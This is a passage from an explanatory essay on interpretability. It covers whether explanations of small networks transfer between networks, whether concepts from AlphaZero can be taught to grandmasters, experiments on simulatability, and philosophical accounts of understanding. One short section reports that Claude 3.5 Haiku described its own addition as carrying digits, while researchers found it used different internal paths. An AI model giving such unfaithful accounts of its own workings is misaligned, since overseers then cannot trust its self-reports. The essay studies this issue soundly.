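| Effects of ablating parts | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9997 (trivial pass) | 0.52 to 0.69 (all fail) |

McCann acknowledges that the three passes on the original network are trivial. The weights match because the explanation consists of them, and the effects match because predicting them is mathematically equivalent to measuring them, apart from small numerical errors. On the other networks, the last two tests turned out to be the same measurement.

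The other networks give nearly the same answers, but how much each part matters in one network poorly predicts how much it matters in another, even after alignment. "The same function in rotated coordinates" therefore describes their activations better than the steps that produce them. All the models are small, and McCann leaves tests on models with more than ten billion parameters to future work.

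### From clock arithmetic to shuffled cards

Modular addition is one of a large family of tasks from group theory, a branch of mathematics, so researchers can test whether an explanation of one task helps with the others. A group is a collection of things that we can combine two at a time, and the result is always in the collection. One member leaves every member it is combined with unchanged, and each member has an inverse that undoes it. When we combine three members in a row, it doesn't matter which neighbouring pair we combine first.

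The hours on a clock form a group under addition. The six ways of shuffling three cards also form a group, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Starting from the order ABC, two of the shuffles leave C at the bottom, giving ABC and BAC. These two shuffles form a smaller group, called a subgroup. Two more shuffles bring B to the bottom (ACB and CAB), and the last two bring A to the bottom (BCA and CBA). Each of the three pairs is a coset of the subgroup. Anyone who knows which coset a shuffle belongs to knows which card ends up at the bottom, but not the order of the other two.

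Chughtai and colleagues asked whether the Clock's method would work for any group. Angles are not enough for shuffles, because the order of two shuffles usually matters, while adding two angles gives the same result in either order. The researchers replaced angles with matrices, which are square grids of numbers. A representation assigns a matrix to each member of the group so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two members. The simplest useful representation for shuffles has a single number in each matrix, 1 for shuffles made up of an even number of swaps and −1 for those made up of an odd number. Combining two odd shuffles gives an even one, just as −1 × −1 = 1.

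The algorithm they proposed has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices for a and b.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix for the combination.
3. For each possible answer c, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes c, and add up the numbers on the diagonal. No answer gets a higher total than the right one.

For clock arithmetic, the matrices are rotations and the total is 2 cos w(a+b−c), which is twice the Clock's score. Each frequency corresponds to a different representation.

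Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups and concluded that all of them used this algorithm. They looked most closely at a network that combines shuffles of five cards, of which there are 120. Two representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in its logits. But when they trained 50 such networks from different random starting weights, the networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. The researchers took this as evidence for "weak universality", in which networks share a family of methods but not the details.

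In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network and came to a different conclusion. They found that the input almost every neuron received from each shuffle depended mainly on the shuffle's coset. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the single-number case.

For example, a network might need to determine whether the top card ends up at the bottom after two shuffles of five cards. This happens only if the first shuffle moves the top card to the same position from which the second shuffle moves a card to the bottom. The network can assign the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions and subtract one position's number from the other's. The result is 0 if the positions match. One neuron can't distinguish 0 from a negative result, but two neurons with opposite signs can, as in the distance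 network. The answers to twenty-five questions like this, one for each combination of card and final position, are enough to identify any shuffle of five cards.

Stander and colleagues' interventions supported this account. When they reversed the sign of what the neurons received from one shuffle, accuracy fell to 0 per cent, but reversing both signs did no harm. When they replaced the neurons' usual rule with one that takes the absolute value, the loss fell, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect. McCracken and colleagues see the coset findings as a challenge to the claim that one algorithm covers all groups.

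*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) argues that both accounts are incomplete. The matrix account doesn't explain how neurons carry out the multiplication. The coset account explains why a neuron's total is 0 when the positions match, but it doesn't rule out totals close to 0 when they differ, which would make the network unreliable.

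Wu and colleagues found a structure that connects the two accounts. With three cards, we can picture it as an equilateral triangle with one card at each corner. Every shuffle corresponds to turning or flipping the triangle, which a matrix can describe. All the shuffles that send a given corner to the same place form a coset. The networks learn sets of points like these corners, usually in more dimensions. For instance, Wu and colleagues extracted the corners of a tetrahedron from the weights of a network trained on shuffles of four cards.

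This also explained why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one representation much more often than another with matrices of the same size. The smallest set for the common representation has five points and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest set for the rarer one has ten points and needs 100.

To test the unified account, Wu and colleagues turned it into compact proofs of accuracy for 100 networks trained on five-card shuffles. The proofs took about a third as long as checking every input, and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. Proofs based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any of them. The proofs based on the unified account guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks, many of which work differently from how the account describes. Some, for example, lack neurons for certain pairs of points. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to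 understand only about half of the networks.

They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the coset account could not be true, and got results in the same direction as before. The original results were therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although different results could have refuted it.

### Can theory predict what a network will learn?

More recent research tries to predict what networks will learn before anyone looks inside them. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any group, training leads each neuron to settle on a single representation (and its mirror image, if it has one). The proof covers a simplified network whose neurons square the sum of their inputs and which trains on every possible pair. For groups in which order doesn't matter, such as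 the hours on a clock, a neuron almost always settles on the representation that was strongest in it at the start. This would explain why networks with different random starting weights learn different representations.

He and colleagues describe their work as an example of "learning mechanics". Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose this name in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* for a mathematical theory of training and its results. Another theoretical paper, *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), finds that networks tend to learn representations with smaller matrices first. The effect is stronger for longer sequences and slight when networks combine only two members of a group, which may be why Chughtai and colleagues found no strict order. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes, researchers still have to train a network to find out which representations it will learn.

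### Repairing a network that can't multiply

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) used what they learned from a successful network to repair an unsuccessful one. After ordinary training, a small transformer multiplied two four-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time, and a larger one did no better. But the small transformer got every test product right when it was trained on examples with worked steps, which the researchers gradually removed until it had to answer directly.

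Long multiplication uses a running total for each digit of the answer. For 17 × 24, the running totals are 28, 20 and 4:

- Units: 7 × 4 = 28, so write 8 and carry 2.
- Tens: 1 × 4 + 7 × 2 + 2 = 20, so write 0 and carry 2.
- Hundreds: 1 × 2 + 2 = 4, so write 4.

When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the middle digits of the answer depend on many products of digit pairs. In the successful network, the first layer attends to pairs of digits and stores information about their products at earlier positions in the text. The second layer retrieves the relevant products. A simple probe could read the running totals much more accurately from this network's activations than from the failed network's. The failed network had learned the first digit and the last three digits of the answer, but not the four in between.

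Bai and colleagues then repeated the ordinary training, but also trained two attention heads to output the running total at each digit of the answer. Errors in that total added to the loss. This network reached 99 per cent accuracy without seeing any worked steps.

The comparison gave the researchers evidence that the failed network lacked running totals, and the repair worked as they expected, though anyone who remembers long multiplication might have suggested running totals without looking inside a network. The researchers acknowledge that the repair suits only this task. The repaired network also didn't use exactly the same method as the one they had studied, since one of its heads attends to all the necessary digits at once.

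In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) disputes Bai and colleagues' broader diagnosis that the difficulty comes from connections between digits that are far apart in the text. Wei argues that these connections are long only because the numbers are written in a line. If the products of single binary digits are laid out in a grid instead, every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the steps from numbers of up to six binary digits, then correctly multiplied every pair tested, including numbers 4,096 binary digits long.

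Wei's network had less to learn, because the grid already contained the products and training supplied the correct result of each step. Transformers given the same grid still failed on longer numbers. Wei's result suggests that Bai and colleagues' explanation of why their transformer failed may not apply to other kinds of network, but it doesn't undermine that explanation for the transformer they studied.

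### Addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the Clock in three such models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B), using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models represented each number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For example, 37 and 47 are at the same point on the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, because they end in the same digit, but at different points on the circle that repeats every 100.

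To check that GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers patched helix-shaped approximations of its activations from one sum into another. The approximations had about 86 per cent of the effect of the real activations. Attention heads first move the helices for a and b to the end of the prompt. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for a + b, and later layers turn this into the answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock, but they could not isolate how the neurons combine the two helices. They suspect that the neurons multiply sines and cosines, but McCracken and colleagues and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute that step even in small networks. It is safer to conclude that the models' addition resembles the Clock. The helix also describes other tasks less completely. On three of the five they tried, including multiplying by 1.5, it did worse than a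 general-purpose approximation.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave a different account of arithmetic in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama3 models. In Llama3-8B, they found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough for most of the model's performance on a given operation. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68, for instance, one neuron activates because the answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Each neuron contributes a little, and together they make the right answer's logit the highest. The researchers classified 91 per cent of the most important neurons as following such rules of thumb. They call the method a "bag of heuristics" and distinguish it from both a single algorithm and a memorised table.

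The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron whose activity repeats every 10 numbers could implement a rule about last digits, and one whose activity repeats every 100 could be responding to a broad range. The bag of heuristics also resembles McCracken and colleagues' account of modular addition, in which each frequency narrows down the possible answers.

The accounts differ on whether the neurons first build a representation of a + b or contribute to the answer independently. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching experiments support the first view in GPT-J, where a helix for a + b reproduced much of the effect of the real activations. They accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses, and that models that split numbers into digits must use additional steps.

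### When an explanation doesn't transfer

A failed transfer can have several causes. In McCann's experiments, autoencoders failed on other models partly because the coordinates had changed, and a rotation restored most of their accuracy. Researchers should therefore try to align two networks before concluding that they work differently.

The explanation may also have been incomplete from the start. The coset account led to no useful proof for any of Wu and colleagues' networks, even those their own account explained well. This suggests a gap in the coset account rather than something unusual about particular networks, although they warn that a better proof might have made more use of the account.

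If an explanation works well on some networks but not others, the rest may have learned something different. Wu and colleagues discovered that some of their networks had missing neurons only because the proofs failed. Those failures are evidence against the claim that every network trained on the task works as the explanation describes, but not against the explanation of the networks where the proofs succeeded.

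A partial success is easy to misread, as when the Clock formula fit the Pizza network fairly well. It helps to test each step separately, as Bai and colleagues did when they looked for running totals in the network that couldn't multiply.

We learn much less from transferring a predictor between accurate networks. Someone who can predict the answers of one network that adds perfectly modulo 113 can predict the answers of all such networks, whether they use the Clock algorithm, the Pizza algorithm or a lookup table.

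## Can the explanation be taught to someone else?

In most of the experiments so far, the people who tested an explanation had also found it. They may have relied on knowledge they never wrote down, or only thought they understood the network. Teaching the explanation to someone else is a way to check, because the learner has only what the teacher passes on and must use it to do something new.

For example, one of the people described earlier multiplies by doubling but always leaves out the row for 16. A learner who knows this can work out that the person will get 544 for 17 × 48 instead of 816, because 48 is 32 + 16, but will get 17 × 36 right. A teacher who has only a hunch about which problems will go wrong can't teach the learner to predict them, even if the hunch is usually correct, and neither can a teacher who has only a formula that the learner can't read.

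Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one can teach to another person or AI, who can then use it on an unseen task. For instance, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can find the beak on an unfamiliar bird.

### Extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero

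An AI that outperforms the tools people have designed for a scientific field probably represents something about the world that people don't know, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that humans lack. AlphaZero is a DeepMind system that taught itself chess without any human games and became stronger than any human player. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had already found many human chess concepts in its activations.

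AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. In any position, the search produces a preferred line of play and some worse ones. The researchers looked for a set of weights, with as many zeros as possible, for which the weighted sum of the network's activations was higher along the preferred line. Suppose three neurons hold 2, 5 and 1 after a move in the preferred line, and 2, 3 and 4 after the corresponding move in a worse line. The weights 0, 1 and 0 give sums of 5 and 3, so the preferred line has the higher sum. Weights that do this at every step are a candidate for the concept behind the plan. If the purpose of the plan is to avoid something, the sum should be lower along the preferred line.

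To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the candidates in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They collected other positions that fitted each candidate and used some of them to train a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version. They tested the student on the remaining positions. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
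- **Novelty.** They tried to reconstruct each candidate from the main patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1 per cent of those left.

As a control, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They improved much less on a concept's test positions than students who had trained on that concept. But the concept-trained students also improved more on random positions, so the examples seem to have also taught them something about chess in general.

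The novelty filter shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, which is weaker than showing that no human knows it.

### Testing four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the study. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first chose moves without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts, and they divided the puzzles between the first and last phases at random.

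In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn hadn't advanced.

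An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for any whole-number changes that fit these counts and that average. As a rougher check, if rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18. Luck is therefore an unlikely but not negligible explanation for the gain.

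### Did the grandmasters learn AlphaZero's concepts?

Even if the improvement is real, it may not come from the concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a strong player might learn only to distrust the natural move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study phase may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive ideas, though they think this is less likely with players who already do so routinely. The puzzles in the last phase may also have been easier, since random assignment doesn't reliably balance difficulty across such small sets.

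The grandmaster study lacked a control that the researchers had used with the student networks. A second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. If they had improved just as much, the concepts would not explain the gain. The researchers could also have added final puzzles for concepts that a player hadn't studied. They describe the study as a proof of concept, which is about right.

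The grandmasters also learned from examples rather than from an explanation. They saw positions and lines of play that anyone able to run AlphaZero could have collected. The network's activations mattered only because the researchers used them to choose the examples. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they may have understood something that the researchers could not put into words. The study is therefore better evidence that AlphaZero contains knowledge people can learn than that the researchers understood that knowledge.

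Human vocabulary may be poorly suited to such knowledge. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays chess at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to 50–65 per cent.

### Predicting a model with and without an explanation

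Other researchers give people an explanation in words or numbers and measure whether it helps them predict a model's outputs. This turns simulatability from a definition into an experiment. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed theirs to rule out several ways of doing well without learning anything from the explanation:

- People made predictions about different inputs from those the explanations covered, because an explanation of an output can give the output away.
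- They made predictions before and after seeing explanations, so that what they had learned from the examples alone would not count.
- The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so people could not succeed by working out the right answer themselves.
- Everyone had to answer every question, so an explanation that applied to only a few inputs had no advantage.

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One of the explanation methods, LIME, fits a weighted sum to a model's behaviour around a single input and shows which features have the most weight.

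LIME raised people's accuracy at predicting the income model by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71 per cent. Explanations that compared an input with a similar known case raised accuracy by about 10 points when people predicted how the model would respond to an altered input. The other 18 comparisons showed no clear effect. With 20 comparisons, about one would pass the usual test of significance by luck, so the two gains are uncertain. People also saw the same examples twice, which may have improved their predictions the second time.

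The participants rated how well each explanation showed why the model gave its answer. These ratings did not predict whether a participant would get the next question right, which is a good reason not to evaluate explanations by asking people whether they find them helpful.

Newer experiments use the explanations that language models write about themselves. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. If the original question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, the new one might be about a sports car. The volunteers did this with and without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, and Hong and Roth told them to predict the model's answer instead of giving their own.

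With the explanations, the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. Some explanations led people to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability, and these volunteers show that an explanation can produce it.

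### Using another model as the student

Experiments with people are expensive and usually small, so researchers also use models as students. One such method comes from *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), an older paper than the one with the same main title that recommends grading explanations with proofs. It trains two students to imitate a teacher model, only one of which receives explanations during training. The value of the explanations is

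accuracy of the student with explanations − accuracy of the student without them

where accuracy means how often a student gives the same answer as the teacher on new inputs. Neither student gets explanations during the test, so explanations can't help by giving the answers away.

The teacher in the main experiment judged film reviews, and each explanation highlighted a tenth of the words in a review. Pruthi and colleagues included two controls. One highlighted random words. The other highlighted the first tenth of the words if the teacher's answer was positive and the next tenth if it was negative, which reveals the answer but nothing about how the teacher reached it. After training on 1,000 reviews, one type of student had these scores:

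| Highlighted words | Agreement with the teacher |
|---|---|
| None | 91.5% |
| Random | 90.6% |
| Chosen to reveal the answer | 82.8% |
| Those with the most attention from the teacher | 93.9% |

The method passed this check, because only the highlights that depended on the teacher's internal activity clearly helped. When Pruthi and colleagues tried a similar experiment with 30 people, the group that saw random highlights was the most accurate, at 75 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for attention and 68 per cent for LIME. The differences were not statistically significant, so they don't show that random highlights are better, but they also provide no evidence that highlights that help a model help a person.

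*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a similar score but also gives the student explanations during the test. It allows only explanations that point to parts of the input, on the grounds that these add no information. But the highlights that revealed the answer in Pruthi and colleagues' control were also parts of the input, so this restriction may not prevent explanations from giving away the answer.

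Language models make convenient students because they can read an explanation without any training, but they already know a great deal. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of classifiers, including one that infers people's occupations from their biographies. The classifiers were wrong on half of the test inputs, so a student that always gave the correct label would score 50 per cent. Yet on several datasets, students given only a description of the task scored above 70 per cent, presumably because they made many of the same mistakes as the classifiers.

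Adding explanations changed little. For one set of medical occupations, an explanation that associated dentists with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" led to the same average score as one that used "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against "dentist". Poché and colleagues suspect that the students mostly solve the task themselves, but have not shown that the students ignore the explanations.

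One remedy is to replace the occupations with labels such as "Class 1", so that the student has to learn what each label means. When Poché and colleagues did this, an "explanation" that only named the occupation behind each label beat all the real methods, even though it contained nothing about how the classifier works. They recommend including a control like this in every such experiment, and testing more of the inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

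### A fluent explanation can be false

A well-written explanation isn't necessarily useful. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model rewrote explanations to be more fluent, but this did not reliably help another model predict the behaviour they described. Plain templates that quoted the relevant sentences worked better.

A useful explanation can also be false. Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but Anthropic's researchers had found that it used separate paths for the sum's rough size and its last digit (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). According to a review of the paper, the last-digit path works like a lookup table, with a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 and that favours answers ending in 5. If the other path narrowed the sum to between 88 and 97, for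 instance, only 95 would fit both.

Claude's explanation is an excellent arithmetic lesson. A child who learned it could add any two numbers, and so could predict Claude's answer whenever Claude was right. The explanation would also do well in most of the experiments above, because they only test whether a learner can predict outputs. Hong and Roth likewise note of their own results that an explanation can improve people's predictions without being faithful.

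To tell the two accounts apart, a learner would have to predict what happens when part of the process fails. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, which has the right last digit but is 10 too small. If Claude uses the two paths, disabling the last-digit path should instead produce answers of about the right size with unreliable last digits. A learner who believed Claude's own explanation would wrongly expect errors like 85.

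Claude was not necessarily lying. Its training text contains many descriptions of carrying, and a model can learn to reproduce them without learning to report its own activations. People, too, may learn to do something one way and explain it another.

### How much depends on the learner?

One objection to teachability as a criterion is that success depends on the student, and an explanation can be true even if a particular student can't follow it. AlphaZero's queen sacrifice would probably teach a beginner nothing, and Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters because they expected that only players at the limits of human knowledge could learn such ideas.

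Learners who already know more can gain less from an explanation. Hong and Roth also gave explanations from GPT-4 and other models to two language models. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points on average for the weaker model and about 15 for the stronger one, largely because the stronger one already predicted well without help. A learner who could already predict everything would show no gain in accuracy, even from a perfect explanation.

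The teacher's skill matters too. In *CLUES* (2022), people learned to classify examples and then wrote explanations for others. The best teachers often had almost perfect accuracy, but their students did much worse on many tasks. *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (2023) tried adapting a language model's explanations to a particular student model. This raised the student's accuracy by about two percentage points, though the improvement was not statistically significant.

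Failure to teach is therefore weak evidence that the teacher doesn't understand. Success is more informative, as long as the researchers report what the learner already knew and control for practice. Testing several kinds of learner also helps. Pruthi and colleagues found moderate to high agreement between student models about which explanations were most useful, so the ranking did not depend entirely on the choice of student.

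### Explanations that only another AI can use

The first learners in the chess study were neural networks, and a concept they could learn might still have been too hard for the grandmasters. Some explanations, such as those the Alignment Research Center hopes to find, may be understandable only to an AI.

Pruthi and colleagues point out that a teacher could pass on all its weights as the explanation, and the student would then imitate it perfectly. They close this loophole by requiring explanations that people can understand and by using students with different architectures, which can't copy the weights.

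Requiring the explanation to be readable by people would settle the question by definition. A fairer test would still require the AI to have a different architecture from the network, and the explanation to be much shorter than the weights. The AI would then have to do something that a copy of the network would not make easy, such as finding a small repair or recognising the same algorithm in a network with different weights. An AI that passed would have as good a claim to understand the network as a person who did. We would learn that the network contains something general enough to teach, but we would not understand it ourselves.

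That could change if the AI could then teach people. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 decompiled a Breakout network into Python programs that a person can read and check against the network. An AI that had learned one of AlphaZero's concepts might likewise describe it in words for grandmasters to try on new positions. Claude's account of how it does addition is a reason to check such a description against the network's activations as well.

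## Is understanding anything more than prediction over more cases?

Someone could accept every experiment described so far and still object that all of them tested predictions. It is easy to restate each of the five proposed marks of understanding as an ability to predict something:

| Mark of understanding | What the person can predict |
|---|---|
| Intervening | What the network will output after somebody changes a neuron |
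| Rebuilding | What a network with handwritten weights will output |
| Accounting for accuracy | How often the network will be right |
| Transferring | What other networks will do |
| Teaching | What a pupil will get right after hearing the explanation |

On the reductionist view, understanding a network is just prediction over a wider range of cases, so prediction falls short of understanding only when it is confined to the network's ordinary inputs.

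### The case for the reductionist view

The best version of this view is the philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward holds that an explanation should let us work out what would have happened if things had been different. For example, the distance network outputs 3 for the inputs 7 and 4. Someone who can explain this output can also say that it would have been 5 if the first input had been 9, and 0 if the first neuron had been disabled. A correlation alone, like the one between a speedometer's reading and a car's speed, doesn't support such answers.

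Woodward writes about causal explanation. The reductionist adds that answers to "what if" questions are predictions about cases that have not come up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Understanding* (2021) quotes a related idea from Robert Nozick, that understanding something "locates it in a network of possibility".

The view explains why a table of a network's ordinary answers falls short, since the table contains nothing about how the network behaves when damaged. It also explains why the difference between the Clock and the Pizza matters, since the two lead to different errors when a network loses a circle. A reductionist can fairly ask what one person could understand about a network that another doesn't, if both would give the same answer to every question about it, whether or not the network is altered.

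### An exact copy of the network

Suppose a researcher has an exact copy of a network and software that can change any activation. The researcher can predict the effect of any ablation or patch by making the change in the copy and reading the output. These predictions are always right, unlike those based on almost any explanation, but running the copy alone doesn't explain any of the network's answers. If understanding were only accurate prediction over enough cases, anyone who downloaded a network's files would already have what they needed to understand it, and interpretability researchers would have nothing left to do.

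If we judged explanations only by their correct predictions, the first translation of Huang and colleagues' decompiled network, at 16 million lines, would be at least as good as their final three-line program.

Neuroscientists have made the same point about brains. *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2018) cites Gao and Ganguli, who consider a simulation of a brain circuit that includes every ion channel. If running this simulation were the only way to predict behaviour, they would be reluctant to say they understood how the brain produces that behaviour.

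If we also gave the researcher copies of other networks and the code that trained them, the researcher could make more predictions but would be no closer to an explanation. This answers a possible reply from the reductionist, that the first copy's range is still too narrow because it contains no information about other networks.

A better reply is that the copy makes the predictions, and the researcher only runs it. To predict without the copy, the researcher would need an explanation short enough to remember and quick enough to use. The reductionist can therefore amend the view by penalizing explanations for their length and for the work of using them. Gurushankar and Grover's definition of reverse engineering partly does this, because it limits the length of the program that chooses the interventions. How much of understanding the amended view captures depends on what else philosophers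 think the copy lacks.

### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression* (2019), argues that understanding something means compressing information about it into a form a person can use. On this account, one person understands something better than another to the extent that the first can produce more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation.

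His main example is a proof in logic. A fellow student once memorised an entire proof for an exam, and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step. An experienced logician remembers only the rules of the system and the general plan of the proof, and can work out the rest. The student may recite more of the proof than the logician can, but he understands it less.

To measure compression, Wilkenfeld adapts a method from statistics called minimum description length. It looks for the hypothesis that minimises

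total length = length of the hypothesis + length of the data, given the hypothesis

Nanda and colleagues' network for addition modulo 113 is an example. A table of its 12,769 answers takes up about 87,000 bits. An exact copy of the network is much longer, since the weights that feed its 512 neurons alone take up about 2.1 million bits, at 32 bits per weight. The shortest description of the answers is "add the two numbers, and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more". This rule gives every answer correctly, but it leaves out the circles and waves in the network's algorithm and would describe a lookup table just as well. Compression leads to the learned algorithm only if the data also include the network's activations and its responses to interventions. An explanation therefore needs both the wide range of cases that Woodward's account suggests and a limit on length.

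Shortness can't be the only condition, because a language model's weights are already far shorter than any table of its answers, so a copy of them would count as an excellent compression. Wilkenfeld avoids this result by counting only representations that a person can use. He says that someone who knows only which button starts a predicting program does not understand much. He also discusses a system of logic that builds everything from a single operation, the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both". It has fewer basic parts than ordinary logic, but most people find it harder to understand because they can only memorise it.

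A reductionist can accept nearly all of this, because it keeps the predictions and adds a penalty for length. Beckmann and a co-author similarly trace understanding to people's need for models that predict the world accurately and are compressed enough to store, demonstrate and pass on.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills holds that someone who understands why something is so must correctly believe an explanation of it and have six abilities, which Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, lists. The faulty multiplier described earlier, who leaves out the row for 16 and gets 136 for 17 × 24, can illustrate them:

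| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Grasp what "the row for 16 is missing" means |
| Explain it in your own words | Tell another person which step went wrong |
| Infer the result from the explanation | Work out that the person will get 136 |
| Infer what would follow in a similar case | Work out that leaving out the row for 8 instead would give 272 |
| Infer the explanation from the result | See 136 and identify the missing row as 16 |
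| Infer the explanation of a similar result | See 272 and identify the missing row as 8 |

With an exact copy of the multiplier, we could find the two results by running it, and the two explanations by trying one fault after another until the copy gave the right number. But running the copy would not help us follow an explanation or give one.

The reductionist can treat the middle two abilities as prediction and the last two as prediction in reverse, from an effect to its cause. If the reductionist also counts the work involved, the person who sees 136 and thinks of the missing 17 × 16 does better than the one who tries every fault. The first two abilities are harder to treat as prediction. The reductionist could say that they are only evidence that someone has not memorised the explanation. This seems plausible, because a person who could make all the inferences quickly but could not put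 them into words might still understand the multiplier. Hills would deny that such a person fully understands, but would agree with the reductionist about what the person can and can't do.

### Understanding without exact calculation

For Henk de Regt, whether a theory is intelligible depends on the scientists using it. They find it intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without calculating them exactly. Chirimuuta quotes de Regt and Dieks's example of an oracle that always predicts correctly. They say it would not count as a scientific theory, because nobody could grasp how it produced its predictions.

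Suppose a network adds modulo 59 by the Pizza method and keeps only one circle, and we want to know which sums it will get wrong. With an exact copy of the network, we can run all 3,481 sums and list the errors. If we know the algorithm, we can say without any calculation that the errors will come from adding numbers nearly opposite each other on the circle. This answer is less precise than the list, but it also applies to a network that adds modulo 61.

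De Regt's criterion is about what people can do with a theory, which he distinguishes from the feeling of having understood it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for real understanding. Hong and Roth's volunteers illustrate the difference, since they became much more confident but hardly more accurate after reading GPT-4's explanations.

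The reductionist can accommodate de Regt's criterion by scoring an explanation lower the more work it takes to reach an answer, and by counting rough answers as partial successes. But the amount of work depends on who does it, so the reductionist has to specify whose work counts. The Clock, for example, is easy only for somebody who remembers school trigonometry. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise argue that the best explanation depends on which concepts a person already has and what they want to do with the explanation.

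### Grasping a correct explanation

According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, other philosophers, including Michael Strevens and Kareem Khalifa, hold that someone understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. Strevens adds that a good explanation mentions only the causes that made a difference. One of his examples is the death of Rasputin, who in the familiar story survived poisoned teacakes and drowned after his killers threw him into a river. An explanation of his death should mention the river but not the teacakes. An exact copy of a network includes every cause, whether or not it makes a difference.

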